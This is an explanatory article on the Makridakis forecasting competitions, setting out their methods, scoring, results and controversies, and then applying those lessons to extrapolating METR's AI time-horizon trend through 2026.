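# The Makridakis Forecasting Competitions and the Extrapolation of AI Progress

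## How the competitions worked and what the first three found

The Makridakis competitions, or M-competitions, are contests in which forecasters apply different methods to the same real data and the organisers score the results. Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher then at the French business school INSEAD, published the first in 1982. The data came mostly from business and economics, such as a firm's monthly sales or a country's yearly output. People who forecast artificial intelligence cite the contests because the early ones supplied well-known evidence that a simple rule for extending past values does about as well as an elaborate statistical model. Anyone predicting AI from a chart of past performance faces a similar choice between simple and elaborate methods.

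### The methods

A time series is a set of measurements of one quantity at successive times. Extrapolation means forecasting the series from its own past values, with no model of what causes them. To compare extrapolation methods, the organisers hold back the last part of each series, fit every method to the rest, and check the forecasts against the held-back values. Accuracy on those values is called out-of-sample accuracy.

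The crudest method is the naive forecast: the last observed value will repeat. It serves mainly as a yardstick.

Exponential smoothing averages all the past values and gives older ones less weight. If Y(t) is the value observed at time t and F(t) the forecast made for that time, the next forecast is

F(t+1) = α·Y(t) + (1 − α)·F(t)

where α lies between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, the latest value gets half the weight, the one before it a quarter, the next an eighth. With α at 1 the method becomes the naive forecast. In this basic form the forecast is flat, the same for next month as for next year, so it lags behind anything that keeps rising.

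Holt's method cures the lag by tracking a slope T as well as a level L:

L(t) = α·Y(t) + (1 − α)·(L(t−1) + T(t−1))

T(t) = β·(L(t) − L(t−1)) + (1 − β)·T(t−1)

The forecast h steps past the last observation, n, is L(n) + h·T(n), a straight line. A damped trend bends that line by shrinking the slope at each step by a fixed factor φ, somewhere between 0 and 1:

forecast = L(n) + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)·T(n)

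ARIMA models, which the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins popularised, take more work. The analyst usually replaces the values with the changes between them until the trend is gone, studies how strongly each value correlates with earlier ones, and chooses how many past values and past errors to put in the equation. The analyst then estimates the weights and checks that the leftover errors look random. Combination averages the forecasts of several methods, so it needs no new model.

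There are many ways to score the errors. As Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler noted in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006), the main measure in the first competition was the average error as a percentage of the outcome, while the third used a symmetric version, sMAPE. This divides each error by the mean of forecast and outcome. For h forecasts of a positive quantity,

sMAPE = (100/h) · Σ |Y − F| / ((Y + F)/2)

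### An invented example

In an invented example, a firm sells 100, 110, 120 and 130 units in four successive years, then 136 and 141 in the next two, which the organisers hold back. The first four years give a last level of 130 and a slope of 10 units a year.

| Method | Forecasts | Errors | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 130, 130 | 6, 11 | 6.3% |
| Full linear trend | 140, 150 | 4, 9 | 4.5% |
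| Trend damped by 0.8 | 138, 144.4 | 2, 3.4 | 1.9% |
| Average of naive and linear | 135, 140 | 1, 1 | 0.7% |

The damped forecast adds 8 in the first year and 6.4 in the second. A single example shows how the methods work but not which is best, because the straight line would have had zero error if sales had risen to 140 and 150.

The example does illustrate a difference that recurs throughout this literature, between fitting past data well and forecasting well. The straight line passes exactly through all four known values. The average of naive and linear would have missed both 120 and 130 by 5, but it forecast best. A good fit is easy to get, since a curve with four adjustable parameters can pass exactly through any four values, even when they partly reflect chance. Statisticians call fitting such chance variation overfitting, and Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in the encyclopedic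 review *Forecasting*, describe exponential smoothing and other simple methods as less prone to it than complex ones.

*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) describes demonstrations that models can fit past data well by chance. They used R², the share of the variation in past data that a model reproduces. Armstrong showed in 1970 that a common way of selecting variables yields a high R² even from random numbers. In 1983 Peach and Webb drew economic variables at random from a data bank, built 50 models in each of three standard forms, and got fit statistics much like those of established models in the economics journals. Testing forecasts on held-back data guards against this, because fitting accidental patterns in the earlier data doesn't improve a method's score unless those patterns recur.

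### The 1979 study and its reception

In *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983), Makridakis recalled that academic forecasters, himself included, had generally thought ARIMA the most accurate technique available. Paul Newbold and Clive Granger had compared methods on 106 series in 1974, and their results favoured ARIMA for short-range forecasts. Makridakis and his colleague Michèle Hibon then tested a larger set of methods on 111 series and found that ARIMA did worse than many of the simple ones. Friends who read a draft of the study asked Makridakis whether he really wanted to publish it.

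Makridakis and Hibon presented the study to the Royal Statistical Society in 1979. Hyndman, in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, calls parts of the discussion shocking. Maurice Priestley argued that a method's performance depends on the model the series follows and on the analyst's skill in identifying it, which implies that a properly chosen ARIMA model should win. Makridakis and Hibon replied that the evidence contradicted his theory. W. G. Gilchrist was amazed that ARIMA did so badly and suspected a technical fault in how they had started the calculation. Chris Chatfield suspected that the problem was Makridakis and Hibon themselves, who he said were "more at home with simple procedures than with Box-Jenkins". They advised him to read the psychological literature on bias.

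Chatfield's criticism was reasonable, apart from its tone. ARIMA requires judgement at several steps, and one person had run every method in the study, so a fair test needed specialists.

### The first competition

In the competition forecasters now call M1, experts in each method produced the forecasts, which is why Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) count it as the first real forecasting competition. Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982), in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, reported on 24 methods, several of them variants of one another, and 1,001 series: 617 monthly, 203 quarterly and 181 yearly. They held back the last 18 values of each monthly series, 8 of each quarterly one and 6 of each yearly one. ARIMA took its analyst, Allan Andersen, more than an hour per series, so he and the experts behind two other demanding methods forecast only every ninth series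 on the list, 111 in all.

Makridakis and Hibon later reduced the results to four conclusions, each with numbers behind it.

Complex methods did not necessarily forecast better than simple ones. Makridakis and colleagues compared the average rank of exponential smoothing without a trend, applied to seasonally adjusted data, with the average ranks of the other leading methods, and found no significant differences at the 1% level. Over all 1,001 series, a difference had to exceed 0.23 of a rank to be significant, and the largest was 0.09. On the 111 series, the threshold was 0.36, and ARIMA's average rank was 0.09 worse than that of exponential smoothing.

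The overall tie combined opposite results on yearly and monthly data. On yearly data, where trends are strong, Holt's method ranked 1.04 places better than smoothing without a trend, against a significance threshold of 0.27, and the other three methods in the test also ranked significantly better. On monthly data, all four ranked significantly worse. Monthly series made up more than 60% of the collection, so they heavily influenced the overall result. The yearly results show that ignoring a strong trend made forecasts worse, but they don't show that complexity helped, because Holt's method is simple too. In the smaller sample, Holt's yearly advantage was 2.22 places, while ARIMA's was 1.13, short of the 1.27 needed for significance.

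The ranking of the methods also depended on the error measure. Bayesian forecasting, which keeps revising its probabilities that a series has jumped or changed slope, had the lowest mean squared error. But it did clearly worse on average percentage error, where Green and Armstrong calculated that the seasonally adjusted smoothing's error was 12.4% lower. The rankings differed partly because squared errors grow with the units of measurement, so a few series with large numbers can dominate the average. Robert Fildes, who ran the Bayesian entry, accepted this and reported that its advantage over smoothing disappeared on a measure without that problem.

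Combining methods did very well. Robert Winkler, who was responsible for the combined entries, reported that a plain average of six methods beat each rival method on between 53% and 70% of the series, 59% on average. An average with weights based on each method's past errors did slightly worse than the plain one. Everette Gardner, a forecaster with the US Navy, was unconvinced. He pointed out that Holt's method alone did about as well as the average of six on median error, and better on squared error.

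The last conclusion was that accuracy depends on how far ahead one forecasts. Smoothing did well one or two periods ahead, but from seven periods on, a method by Rudolf Lewandowski was best. Gardner attributed its success to a trend that usually flattened as the forecast went further out, where straight-line trends tended to overshoot. Armstrong and Lusk proposed testing the general hypothesis that weakening the trend, as a damped trend does, improves long-range forecasts.

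Accuracy varied far more between series than between methods. Robert McLaughlin, a practising forecaster, also measured how much of the actual change the methods had predicted. On 68 monthly series, up to a year ahead, the naive forecast was off by 20% on average, and the best method predicted 38% of that change. Most of this success came from predicting seasonal patterns. When he seasonally adjusted the naive forecast too, only six of the 15 methods he examined beat it.

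### Objections and replies

Newbold wrote the fullest criticism of M1. He suggested calling it "the forecasting competition to end all forecasting competitions" and hoped it would be the last. His central complaint was that real forecasters plot the data, look for outliers and use what they know about the business, whereas 22 of the 24 methods had run with no human involvement beyond operating the computer. He wanted case studies instead, each devoting a great deal of effort to a single problem.

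Makridakis replied with the example of a manufacturer that stocks a thousand items and needs a forecast for each. Nobody there can study every chart, and if inventory costs half a billion dollars a year, a 10% saving is worth $50 million. On case studies, he recalled that Chatfield had co-written one using ARIMA in 1973, and that critics had promptly said it applied the method improperly. Robert Carbone, another M1 participant, cited a separate experiment in which neither expertise, nor individual analysis of each series, nor judgemental revision of the forecasts made them more accurate. That experiment is the better answer to both Newbold and Chatfield, since it tested the skill they said was missing. The inventory example shows only that automatic methods are useful where there are thousands of forecasts to make, which is of little help with a single important one.

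Newbold also objected to the significance tests. The organisers had picked series to cover a wide range of types rather than drawing them at random from a defined population, so he thought formal inference from them was impossible. Fildes answered that agricultural experiments do not begin with random fields either. This is a fair defence of running experiments, but it does not resolve Newbold's objection. The results describe series like those in the collection, and anyone applying them to another kind of series has to argue that it is similar.

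David Pack, who used ARIMA professionally, complained that all the forecasts for a series started from the same date. Carbone and Andersen therefore re-ran ARIMA and Carbone's own automatic method from many dates, making 1,528 one-step forecasts with each. Average errors hardly changed, which Carbone took as vindication. He was right about the size of the errors, but the ranking of the two methods reversed. ARIMA's average error had been 10.3%, against 9.8% for Carbone's method, and was now 9.8% against 10.2%. Gaps of half a percentage point in M1 are evidently too small to rank methods by.

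### M2, M3 and the Theta method

The second competition, M2, let forecasters use their judgement. It ran in real time and used only 29 series, 23 from four companies and six on the wider economy. Forecasters received the first data in the summer of 1987, could question the companies through an intermediary, and made their forecasts that November. A year later they saw their results and forecast again. Five human forecasters took part alongside 11 automatic methods. The organisers published the results in 1993 and judged them statistically identical to those of M1. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) list M2 with M1 and the 1979 study as cases where simple models beat ARIMA. Chatfield praised the design this time, but still thought the participants knew less about the companies than a forecaster working inside one would. With so few series, the failure to find that judgement helps is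 also fairly weak evidence that it does not.

For M3, Makridakis and Hibon returned to a large sample, comparing 24 methods on 3,003 yearly, quarterly, monthly and other series. They published the results in 2000 and called the competition a final attempt to settle the question. They concluded that the earlier findings held, but Hyndman has pointed out that the two best performers were not obviously simple. One was ForecastPro, a commercial program that chooses between exponential smoothing and ARIMA for each series. The other, the Theta method, did best of all, and Hyndman found its inventors' description of it highly complicated and confusing.

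The Theta method fits a straight line to the whole series. It then doubles every departure from that line to make a new series, which it forecasts by exponential smoothing. The final forecast is the average of the smoothed forecast and the extended line. In 2003 Hyndman and Baki Billah proved that the method is equivalent to exponential smoothing plus a steady drift of half the fitted slope. The smoothed forecast is flat and the line rises by its full slope at every step, so their average rises by half the slope. In the invented example above, the line fits perfectly, so there are no departures to double. With α at 1, the Theta method would forecast 135 and 140, the same as the average of the naive and linear forecasts.

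The Theta method, which won M3, thus turned out to be simple. Green and Armstrong reviewed 97 comparisons of simple and complex forecasting in 32 papers and found no paper in which the balance of evidence favoured complexity. In the 25 papers with usable numbers, complexity raised the error by 27% on average. But Green and Armstrong define a simple method as one its users can understand, so the Theta method could have counted as complex in 2000 and simple in 2003, even though its forecasts were the same. The firmer but narrower lesson from M3 is that a forecast following half the trend beat forecasts following all of it or none.

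Neural networks barely featured. M3 had only one such entry, and it did relatively poorly. A follow-up contest in 2006 tested more than 60 algorithms on 111 of M3's monthly series, and none beat the original M3 entrants. Hyndman blamed a lack of data, since even the longest series had only 126 observations, too few to fit a good network. Machine learning began to win only in the later competitions.

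## The later competitions, where machine learning began to win

Machine-learning methods adjust a flexible model, often one with thousands of parameters, until its predictions match example data. By 2018 hundreds of papers had proposed such methods for forecasting, but few had compared them with standard methods on many series. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) made that comparison in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* after failing to replicate a 2017 article that reported very accurate forecasts of share prices, which move almost at random. They never received an answer to their requests for details.

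The three researchers took 1,045 monthly series from M3, held back the last 18 months of each, and tested eight statistical methods against ten machine-learning ones. For forecasts one month ahead, the six most accurate methods were all statistical. Most of the machine-learning methods were less accurate than even Naive2, the naive forecast with a seasonal adjustment. The researchers tested only the two most accurate machine-learning methods, both neural networks, on longer-range forecasts.

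| Method | Average sMAPE over 18 months |
|---|---|
| Theta | 10.89% |
| Average of three smoothing methods | 10.97% |
| Damped trend | 11.02% |
| ARIMA | 11.28% |
| Best neural network | 12.09% |
| Naive2 | 12.77% |

The results again showed overfitting. The network that fitted the past most closely had a one-month error of 9.57%, against 7.12% for an exponential smoothing program with a looser fit. The highest one-month error, 11.67%, came from an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a series in order and carries information forward from earlier values. Yet LSTMs were part of the method that won the next competition a few months later. In the 2018 study, each network had trained on a single series of at most 108 monthly values.

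### M4 and its scores

M4 ran from January to May 2018. The organisers drew 100,000 series at random from a database of 900,000, which partly answers Newbold's complaint that M1's series were hand-picked. About 95% were yearly, quarterly or monthly. *The M4 Competition* (2020), the full report, covers 61 methods, including the organisers' benchmarks.

Besides sMAPE, the organisers used the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE:

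MASE = (average of |Y − F| over the forecasts) / (average of |Y(t) − Y(t−m)| over the earlier data)

Here m is the length of the seasonal cycle, 12 for monthly data and 1 for yearly data. With yearly data, the denominator is the average error the naive forecast would have made in the past when predicting one year ahead. In the invented example of the firm whose sales rose from 100 to 130, the denominator is 10. The naive forecast then missed by 6 and 11, or 8.5 on average, so its MASE is 0.85, compared with 0.27 for the damped trend.

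The official ranking, according to Makridakis Open Forecasting Center's *M4 competition* page, used a score called OWA, the overall weighted average. It compares both errors with those of Naive2:

OWA = ½ · (sMAPE / sMAPE of Naive2 + MASE / MASE of Naive2)

Anything below 1 beats Naive2. The damped trend in the example scores 0.31.

*The M4 Competition* (2018), the organisers' first report, states that all six pure machine-learning entries were less accurate than a plain average of three smoothing methods (without a trend, with Holt's trend and with a damped trend). Only one beat Naive2. Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. But Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, won with a hybrid of smoothing and neural networks. Its sMAPE was nearly 10% lower than that of the plain average, whereas the best method in M3 had beaten the same average by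 4%.

### How Smyl's hybrid works

Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, explains that the M4 series came without dates and had varied seasonal patterns, which a network could not learn from the calendar. Exponential smoothing therefore handles each series' level and season. For monthly data the formulas are

L(t) = α·Y(t)/S(t) + (1 − α)·L(t−1)

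S(t+12) = β·Y(t)/L(t) + (1 − β)·S(t)

where L is the level and S a seasonal factor, such as 1.3 for a December in which sales run 30% above the level. Holt's straight-line trend is missing, because the network supplies the trend.

Next, the program divides a window of recent values by the latest level and by the seasonal factors. A yearly series of 100, 110, 120 and 130 with a level of 130 becomes 0.77, 0.85, 0.92 and 1. A series ten times as large would produce the same numbers, so one network can train on both. Smyl's scaling also preserves the strength of the trend. A rise from 100 to 110 becomes 0.91 to 1, while a rise from 100 to 200 becomes 0.5 to 1. The more common practice of rescaling each series to run from 0 to 1 would have made the two look the same.

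The program takes logarithms of these ratios, to limit the influence of outliers, and feeds them to the LSTM. The network returns a value for every period ahead at once, and the program reverses the scaling:

forecast = exp(network output) · L(n) · S

If the output corresponds to a multiplier of 1.05, a yearly series at level 130 gets a forecast of 136.5.

Each series has its own α, β and starting seasonal factors, while all the series in a large group share the network's weights. Training adjusts both kinds of parameter together, in small steps that reduce the forecast error, so it tunes the smoothing to help the whole system forecast rather than to fit each series separately. Smyl then averaged the forecasts from several training runs.

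Cross-learning means training one model on many series at once, so that the forecast for each series draws on patterns in the others. A yearly M4 series could have as few as 13 values, too few to show how similar trends usually bend, but the 23,000 yearly series together contain much more evidence. A damped trend flattens according to a fixed formula, whereas Smyl's network could learn the shape of the bend from the data.

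### Learning how to average

The runner-up, from the University of A Coruña and Monash University, used machine learning only to decide how much weight to give each standard method. The program first withholds the end of each series, forecasts it with every method and records the errors. It also calculates 42 features of each series, including the strength of its trend and seasonality, according to *An Accurate and Fully-Automated Ensemble Model for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* (2020). It then trains a model across all series to turn these features into weights that minimize the weighted errors.

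That model consists of gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the trend is strong, and assigns a number to each final group. Boosting builds trees in sequence, each one correcting the errors left by those before it, and adds up their outputs. Here the trees give each forecasting method a score p, which a function called softmax turns into a weight, as *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (2022) describes:

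weight of method i = exp(pᵢ) / Σ exp(pⱼ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would give three methods weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. To forecast a new series, the program calculates the series' features, looks up the weights and uses them to average the methods' forecasts.

In M1, weights based on past errors had done slightly worse than a plain average. *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (2022) reports that the runner-up's weights beat a plain average of the same methods, with a 14% lower OWA. A plausible reason is that 100,000 series gave the program enough examples to learn when each method works.

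Both leaders also produced good 95% prediction intervals, ranges that should contain the outcome 95% of the time. M4 scored each interval by its width plus a penalty of 40 times any distance by which the outcome fell outside it. The organisers also checked what share of outcomes fell inside the intervals. University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions* says both methods specified their intervals correctly and were the first the organisers knew of to do so. Other methods had considerably underestimated the uncertainty.

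M4 was still only a partial victory for machine learning. A simple median of four statistical methods came sixth, close behind the runner-up. *FFORMPP* (2019) reports average MASEs of 1.53, 1.54 and 1.54 for the three leading entries, and Smyl's hybrid trailed the other two on weekly, daily and hourly data. In *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (2019), Castle, Doornik and Hendry drew on their own entry and on successful methods in M3 and M4. Their advice included damping trends and averaging the forecasts of all reasonable methods, which is close to the lessons drawn from M1 in 1982.

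### M5: machine learning wins outright

M5 took place from March to June 2020 on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes 42,840 series of daily unit sales at Walmart. Of these, 30,490 each tracked one product in one store, often with many days of zero sales. The rest were totals, such as sales by department, by state or across all ten stores. Entrants used more than five years of data to forecast the following 28 days. Unlike earlier entrants, they also received prices, a calendar of holidays and sporting events, and the days on which shoppers could use federal food benefits.

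The winner, YeonJun Im, was an undergraduate in South Korea with little knowledge of forecasting. Im used LightGBM, a fast program for building gradient-boosted trees. In M4 such trees had weighted the forecasts of other methods, but Im's trees forecast sales directly from past sales, price, date and promotions. A tree might separate weekends from weekdays, then low-price days from high-price days. Im trained 220 models on different groupings of the data and averaged six of them for each series.

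Im's error was 22.4% lower than the best benchmark's, which applied exponential smoothing to each product in each store and added up the results. The organisers called M5 the first competition in which all the top methods were purely machine learning and significantly better than every statistical benchmark.

Using machine learning did not guarantee a good result, though. Of 5,507 teams, only 415 (7.5%) beat the smoothing benchmark, and more than half did worse than the plain naive forecast. Another 257 teams had submitted forecasts good enough to beat the benchmark but chose a worse set for the final evaluation, probably because their own tests were misleading. The organisers had little information about most teams' methods, but assumed from Kaggle's membership that the competitors knew machine learning.

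The top 50 teams cut the benchmark's error by an average of 40% for total sales, but by only 3% for individual products, where chance plays a larger part. As in M1, the ranking depended on the measure. The scoring gave more weight to series that brought in more money, and the leading teams optimised for that. Im's entry beat the benchmark on only 58.5% of series. When the organisers instead ranked methods on each series and averaged the ranks, Im came 13th and the runner-up fell below the smoothing benchmark.

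### M6: forecasting the stock market

M6 moved to a much harder subject. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) reports on a live contest covering 50 American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds. In 12 rounds between March 2022 and early 2023, teams forecast how each asset would perform over the next four weeks relative to the others, giving the probability that its return would fall in the lowest fifth, the second fifth and so on. They could use any data they liked.

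The benchmark gave each quintile a probability of 20%. Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 38 (23.3%) beat it over the whole contest, and three beat it in all 12 rounds. Teams also chose investments, and 47 earned better risk-adjusted returns than a portfolio spread equally over all 100 assets. Only 11 teams beat both benchmarks.

These shares may understate how well a determined forecaster could do. If a team did not submit a new forecast, the organisers reused its last one, and 39 of the 163 teams submitted only once. All five winners of forecasting prizes updated their forecasts every round. Even so, the modest success rate suggests that modern methods help little where the past contains few lasting patterns. Traders have an incentive to act on any pattern they find in prices, and doing so tends to remove the pattern.

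### Why machine learning gained

The strongest evidence for cross-learning comes from M5, where essentially all of the top 50 methods used it. The Walmart series suited it well because they covered the same dates and often moved together. A model could learn the effect of a holiday from thousands of products and apply it to a product that had been on sale for only a few months. The LSTM's improvement between the 2018 study and M4 is further evidence, although Smyl also added smoothing and a better network design.

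Explanatory data also helped, including in statistical methods. Past sales alone don't show which promotions a store has scheduled. M5's organisers ran the same exponential smoothing models with and without information on promotions and events. The information cut the error by 5.7% on average and by 25.5% for total sales. For ARIMA, it cut the error by 13% on average.

The extra information does not explain all of Im's lead. The organisers' figures imply that Im's error was also about 23% below that of the smoothing benchmark that used promotions and events. The comparison is imperfect because that benchmark forecast total sales before dividing them among products, and it did not use prices. The organisers say the rest of the improvement probably came from cross-learning and from the trees' ability to model nonlinear effects.

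Larger samples made both possible. The longest M3 series had 126 values, while M5's initial data covered 1,913 days for each of 30,490 combinations of product and store, or up to 58 million values. Flexible models need many examples to separate lasting patterns from chance, and cross-learning let entrants pool examples from different series. M5 changed the amount of data, the kind of data and the entrants at once, so its results cannot show exactly how much each contributed.

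### How representative the data are

M4 was broad, with 100,000 series from finance, industry, demography and other fields. But the series were drawn at random from a database, so they represent that database rather than everything people need to forecast. Castle and colleagues also objected that the series were anonymous and had unknown, differing dates, so entrants could not apply knowledge of the subject or use one series to predict another. That arguably handicapped methods that rely on such information, including some machine-learning methods.

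A larger sample did not make the rankings stable over time, either. When Castle and colleagues moved the starting date of the forecasts, the order of the methods could change, and errors varied about as much on M4's 23,000 yearly series as on M3's 645. More series reduce the influence of any single one, but a recession or a boom can affect thousands at once. M5 had this weakness to a greater degree, because its final ranking was based on one 28-day period at one company.

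Theodorou, Wang and colleagues say in *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* that the value of M5's findings for other retailers depends on how similar their sales are to Walmart's. Some evidence supports applying the findings elsewhere in retail. M5's organisers cite an earlier study of a large Greek retailer in which some machine-learning methods, especially those with cross-learning, beat standard statistical ones. Winning entries in two earlier Kaggle contests, on grocery sales and restaurant visits, had also used LightGBM. The organisers warn against generalising beyond retail, except for broad lessons about how to choose and test methods.

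*Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting*, a 2025 review, finds a definite trend of improving machine-learning forecasts but notes that the competitions mostly involved forecasting each series separately. They offer little evidence on forecasting several interacting quantities together or on predicting rare extremes.

### Pretrained models

Developers have since taken cross-learning further with pretrained time-series models, which are trained once on a large collection of series and then forecast new ones without further training. Examples include Nixtla's TimeGPT, Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos. *Time Series Forecasting*, a page on the benchmark-tracking website CodeSOTA, says such models rival exponential smoothing and ARIMA, but that simple combinations of statistical methods still win on many tasks that involve a single series. The page is an unsigned summary, so it is weak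 evidence about how the two approaches compare today.

Testing pretrained models fairly is also harder. M4's organisers published the held-back values in July 2018, so a newer model may have trained on the outcomes it is supposed to forecast. A live contest like M6 avoids that problem, because the outcomes do not yet exist when the forecasts are due. No M-competition after M6 appears to have reported results.

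## How trend forecasts of AI progress have turned out

The evidence on how well trends predict AI progress comes from published, dated forecasts, since no M-competition has scored forecasts of it. The most prominent extend a data series that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has maintained since 2025.

### How METR draws its line

METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to attempt them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempts each task, six times in the current procedure. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the next step is to fit a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the task's length, t. One way to write it is

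p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which p is 50%. For example, if h were one hour and β were 1, the model would succeed on 75% of 20-minute tasks and 25% of three-hour tasks.

METR then takes the leading models, plots the logarithm of each one's horizon against its release date, d, and fits a straight line:

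log₂ h = a + b·d

If d is in months, the horizon doubles every 1/b months. Extending the line is extrapolation in the strict sense, because the equation has no terms for chips, spending or research.

METR introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR forecast that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons accounted for 98% of their variation. This is a very close fit to past data, but the M-competitions showed that such a fit is a poor guide to forecast accuracy.

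### How the doubling time fell

Later estimates of the doubling time were shorter. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 135 days for that year so far, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks. It had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, increasing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the estimates for earlier models and raising them for later ones made the trend steeper, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

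The new tasks account for only part of the apparent acceleration. On the old tasks alone, the doubling time was 196 days over the whole period and 109 days since 2024.

Some of the rapid growth in AI time horizons may also come from how METR converts human time into difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models crossed most of that range in 2023 and 2024, which may explain some of their rapid growth in those years. It can't explain rapid growth after early 2025, because the best models had already passed that range.

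Estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation tried. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since an error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the doubling time.

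By May 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy for the best models, and METR warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update added tasks that take people far longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

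### A forecast over 21 months

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour on the January 2026 tasks. What would a trend have predicted for November 2026, 21 months later? A seven-month doubling time gives three doublings:

1 hour · 2³ = 8 hours

Damping the trend by 0.9 every seven months turns the three doublings into 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 of a doubling, 2.439 in all:

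1 hour · 2^2.439 ≈ 5.4 hours

A four-month doubling time gives 5.25 doublings:

1 hour · 2^5.25 ≈ 38 hours

METR had already raised the possibility of a rate close to four months in March 2025, when it noted that growth might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months, although the evidence came from only six models.

METR's figure is 27 hours. The forecast that assumes a four-month doubling time is 38 hours, too high by a factor of 1.4, and the one that assumes seven months is too low by a factor of 3.4. Damping makes the seven-month forecast worse. Damping at the same rate lowers the four-month forecast to 19 hours, which is too low by a factor of about 1.4. Damping changed the forecasts by a factor of 1.5 or 2, while the choice of doubling time changed the undamped forecast almost fivefold.

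METR's January 2026 estimates show the same thing with a wider range. Each row below starts from one hour and runs for 21 months.

| Models included in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Forecast | Doubling time, new tasks | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 10 hours | 196 days | 10 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 15 hours | 131 days | 29 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 58 hours | 89 days | 145 hours |

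(For the earliest models, the new-task fit since 2019 reuses the old estimates.) These fits include models released during 2025, so nobody could have used them in February of that year. The line fitted to the new tasks since 2023 comes closest to 27 hours, but nothing in the data available at the start indicated that it would. Every row uses the same method, a straight line fitted to logarithms, but the forecasts differ by a factor of almost 15.

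The comparison with 27 hours is rough because the starting value and the outcome were measured on different tasks. It understates growth if the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, and overstates growth if they are easier. But the seven-month forecast would be right only if the new tasks inflated horizons more than threefold. The largest revision in January was by a factor of 2.3, for one version of GPT-4.

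An earlier comparison uses the same tasks throughout. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours on the January tasks, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of one hour a year earlier, a seven-month doubling time gives 3.3 hours, which is below the interval, and a four-month doubling time gives 8 hours, which is inside it. The starting value is also uncertain. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 106 minutes, the top of its own interval, the seven-month trend gives 5.8 hours, which is just inside the interval for Opus 4.6. The seven-month trend was therefore probably too slow even on unchanged tasks, but the evidence is less decisive than the central estimates suggest.

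### Two forecasters who departed from the trend

In early 2025 Greenblatt saw reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. That might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks and 3.6 hours on the revised ones. A horizon of one hour in February would grow to 1.7 hours by early August if it doubled every seven months, and to 2.6 hours if it doubled every four. Both projections were closer to GPT-5's results than the eight-hour scenario was.

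On January 14, 2026, Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, published a prediction of AI models' time horizon at the end of that year. The best measured model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours.

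Seven weeks later, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative. METR had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. AI agents had also managed some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra now guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026, if METR could still measure them.

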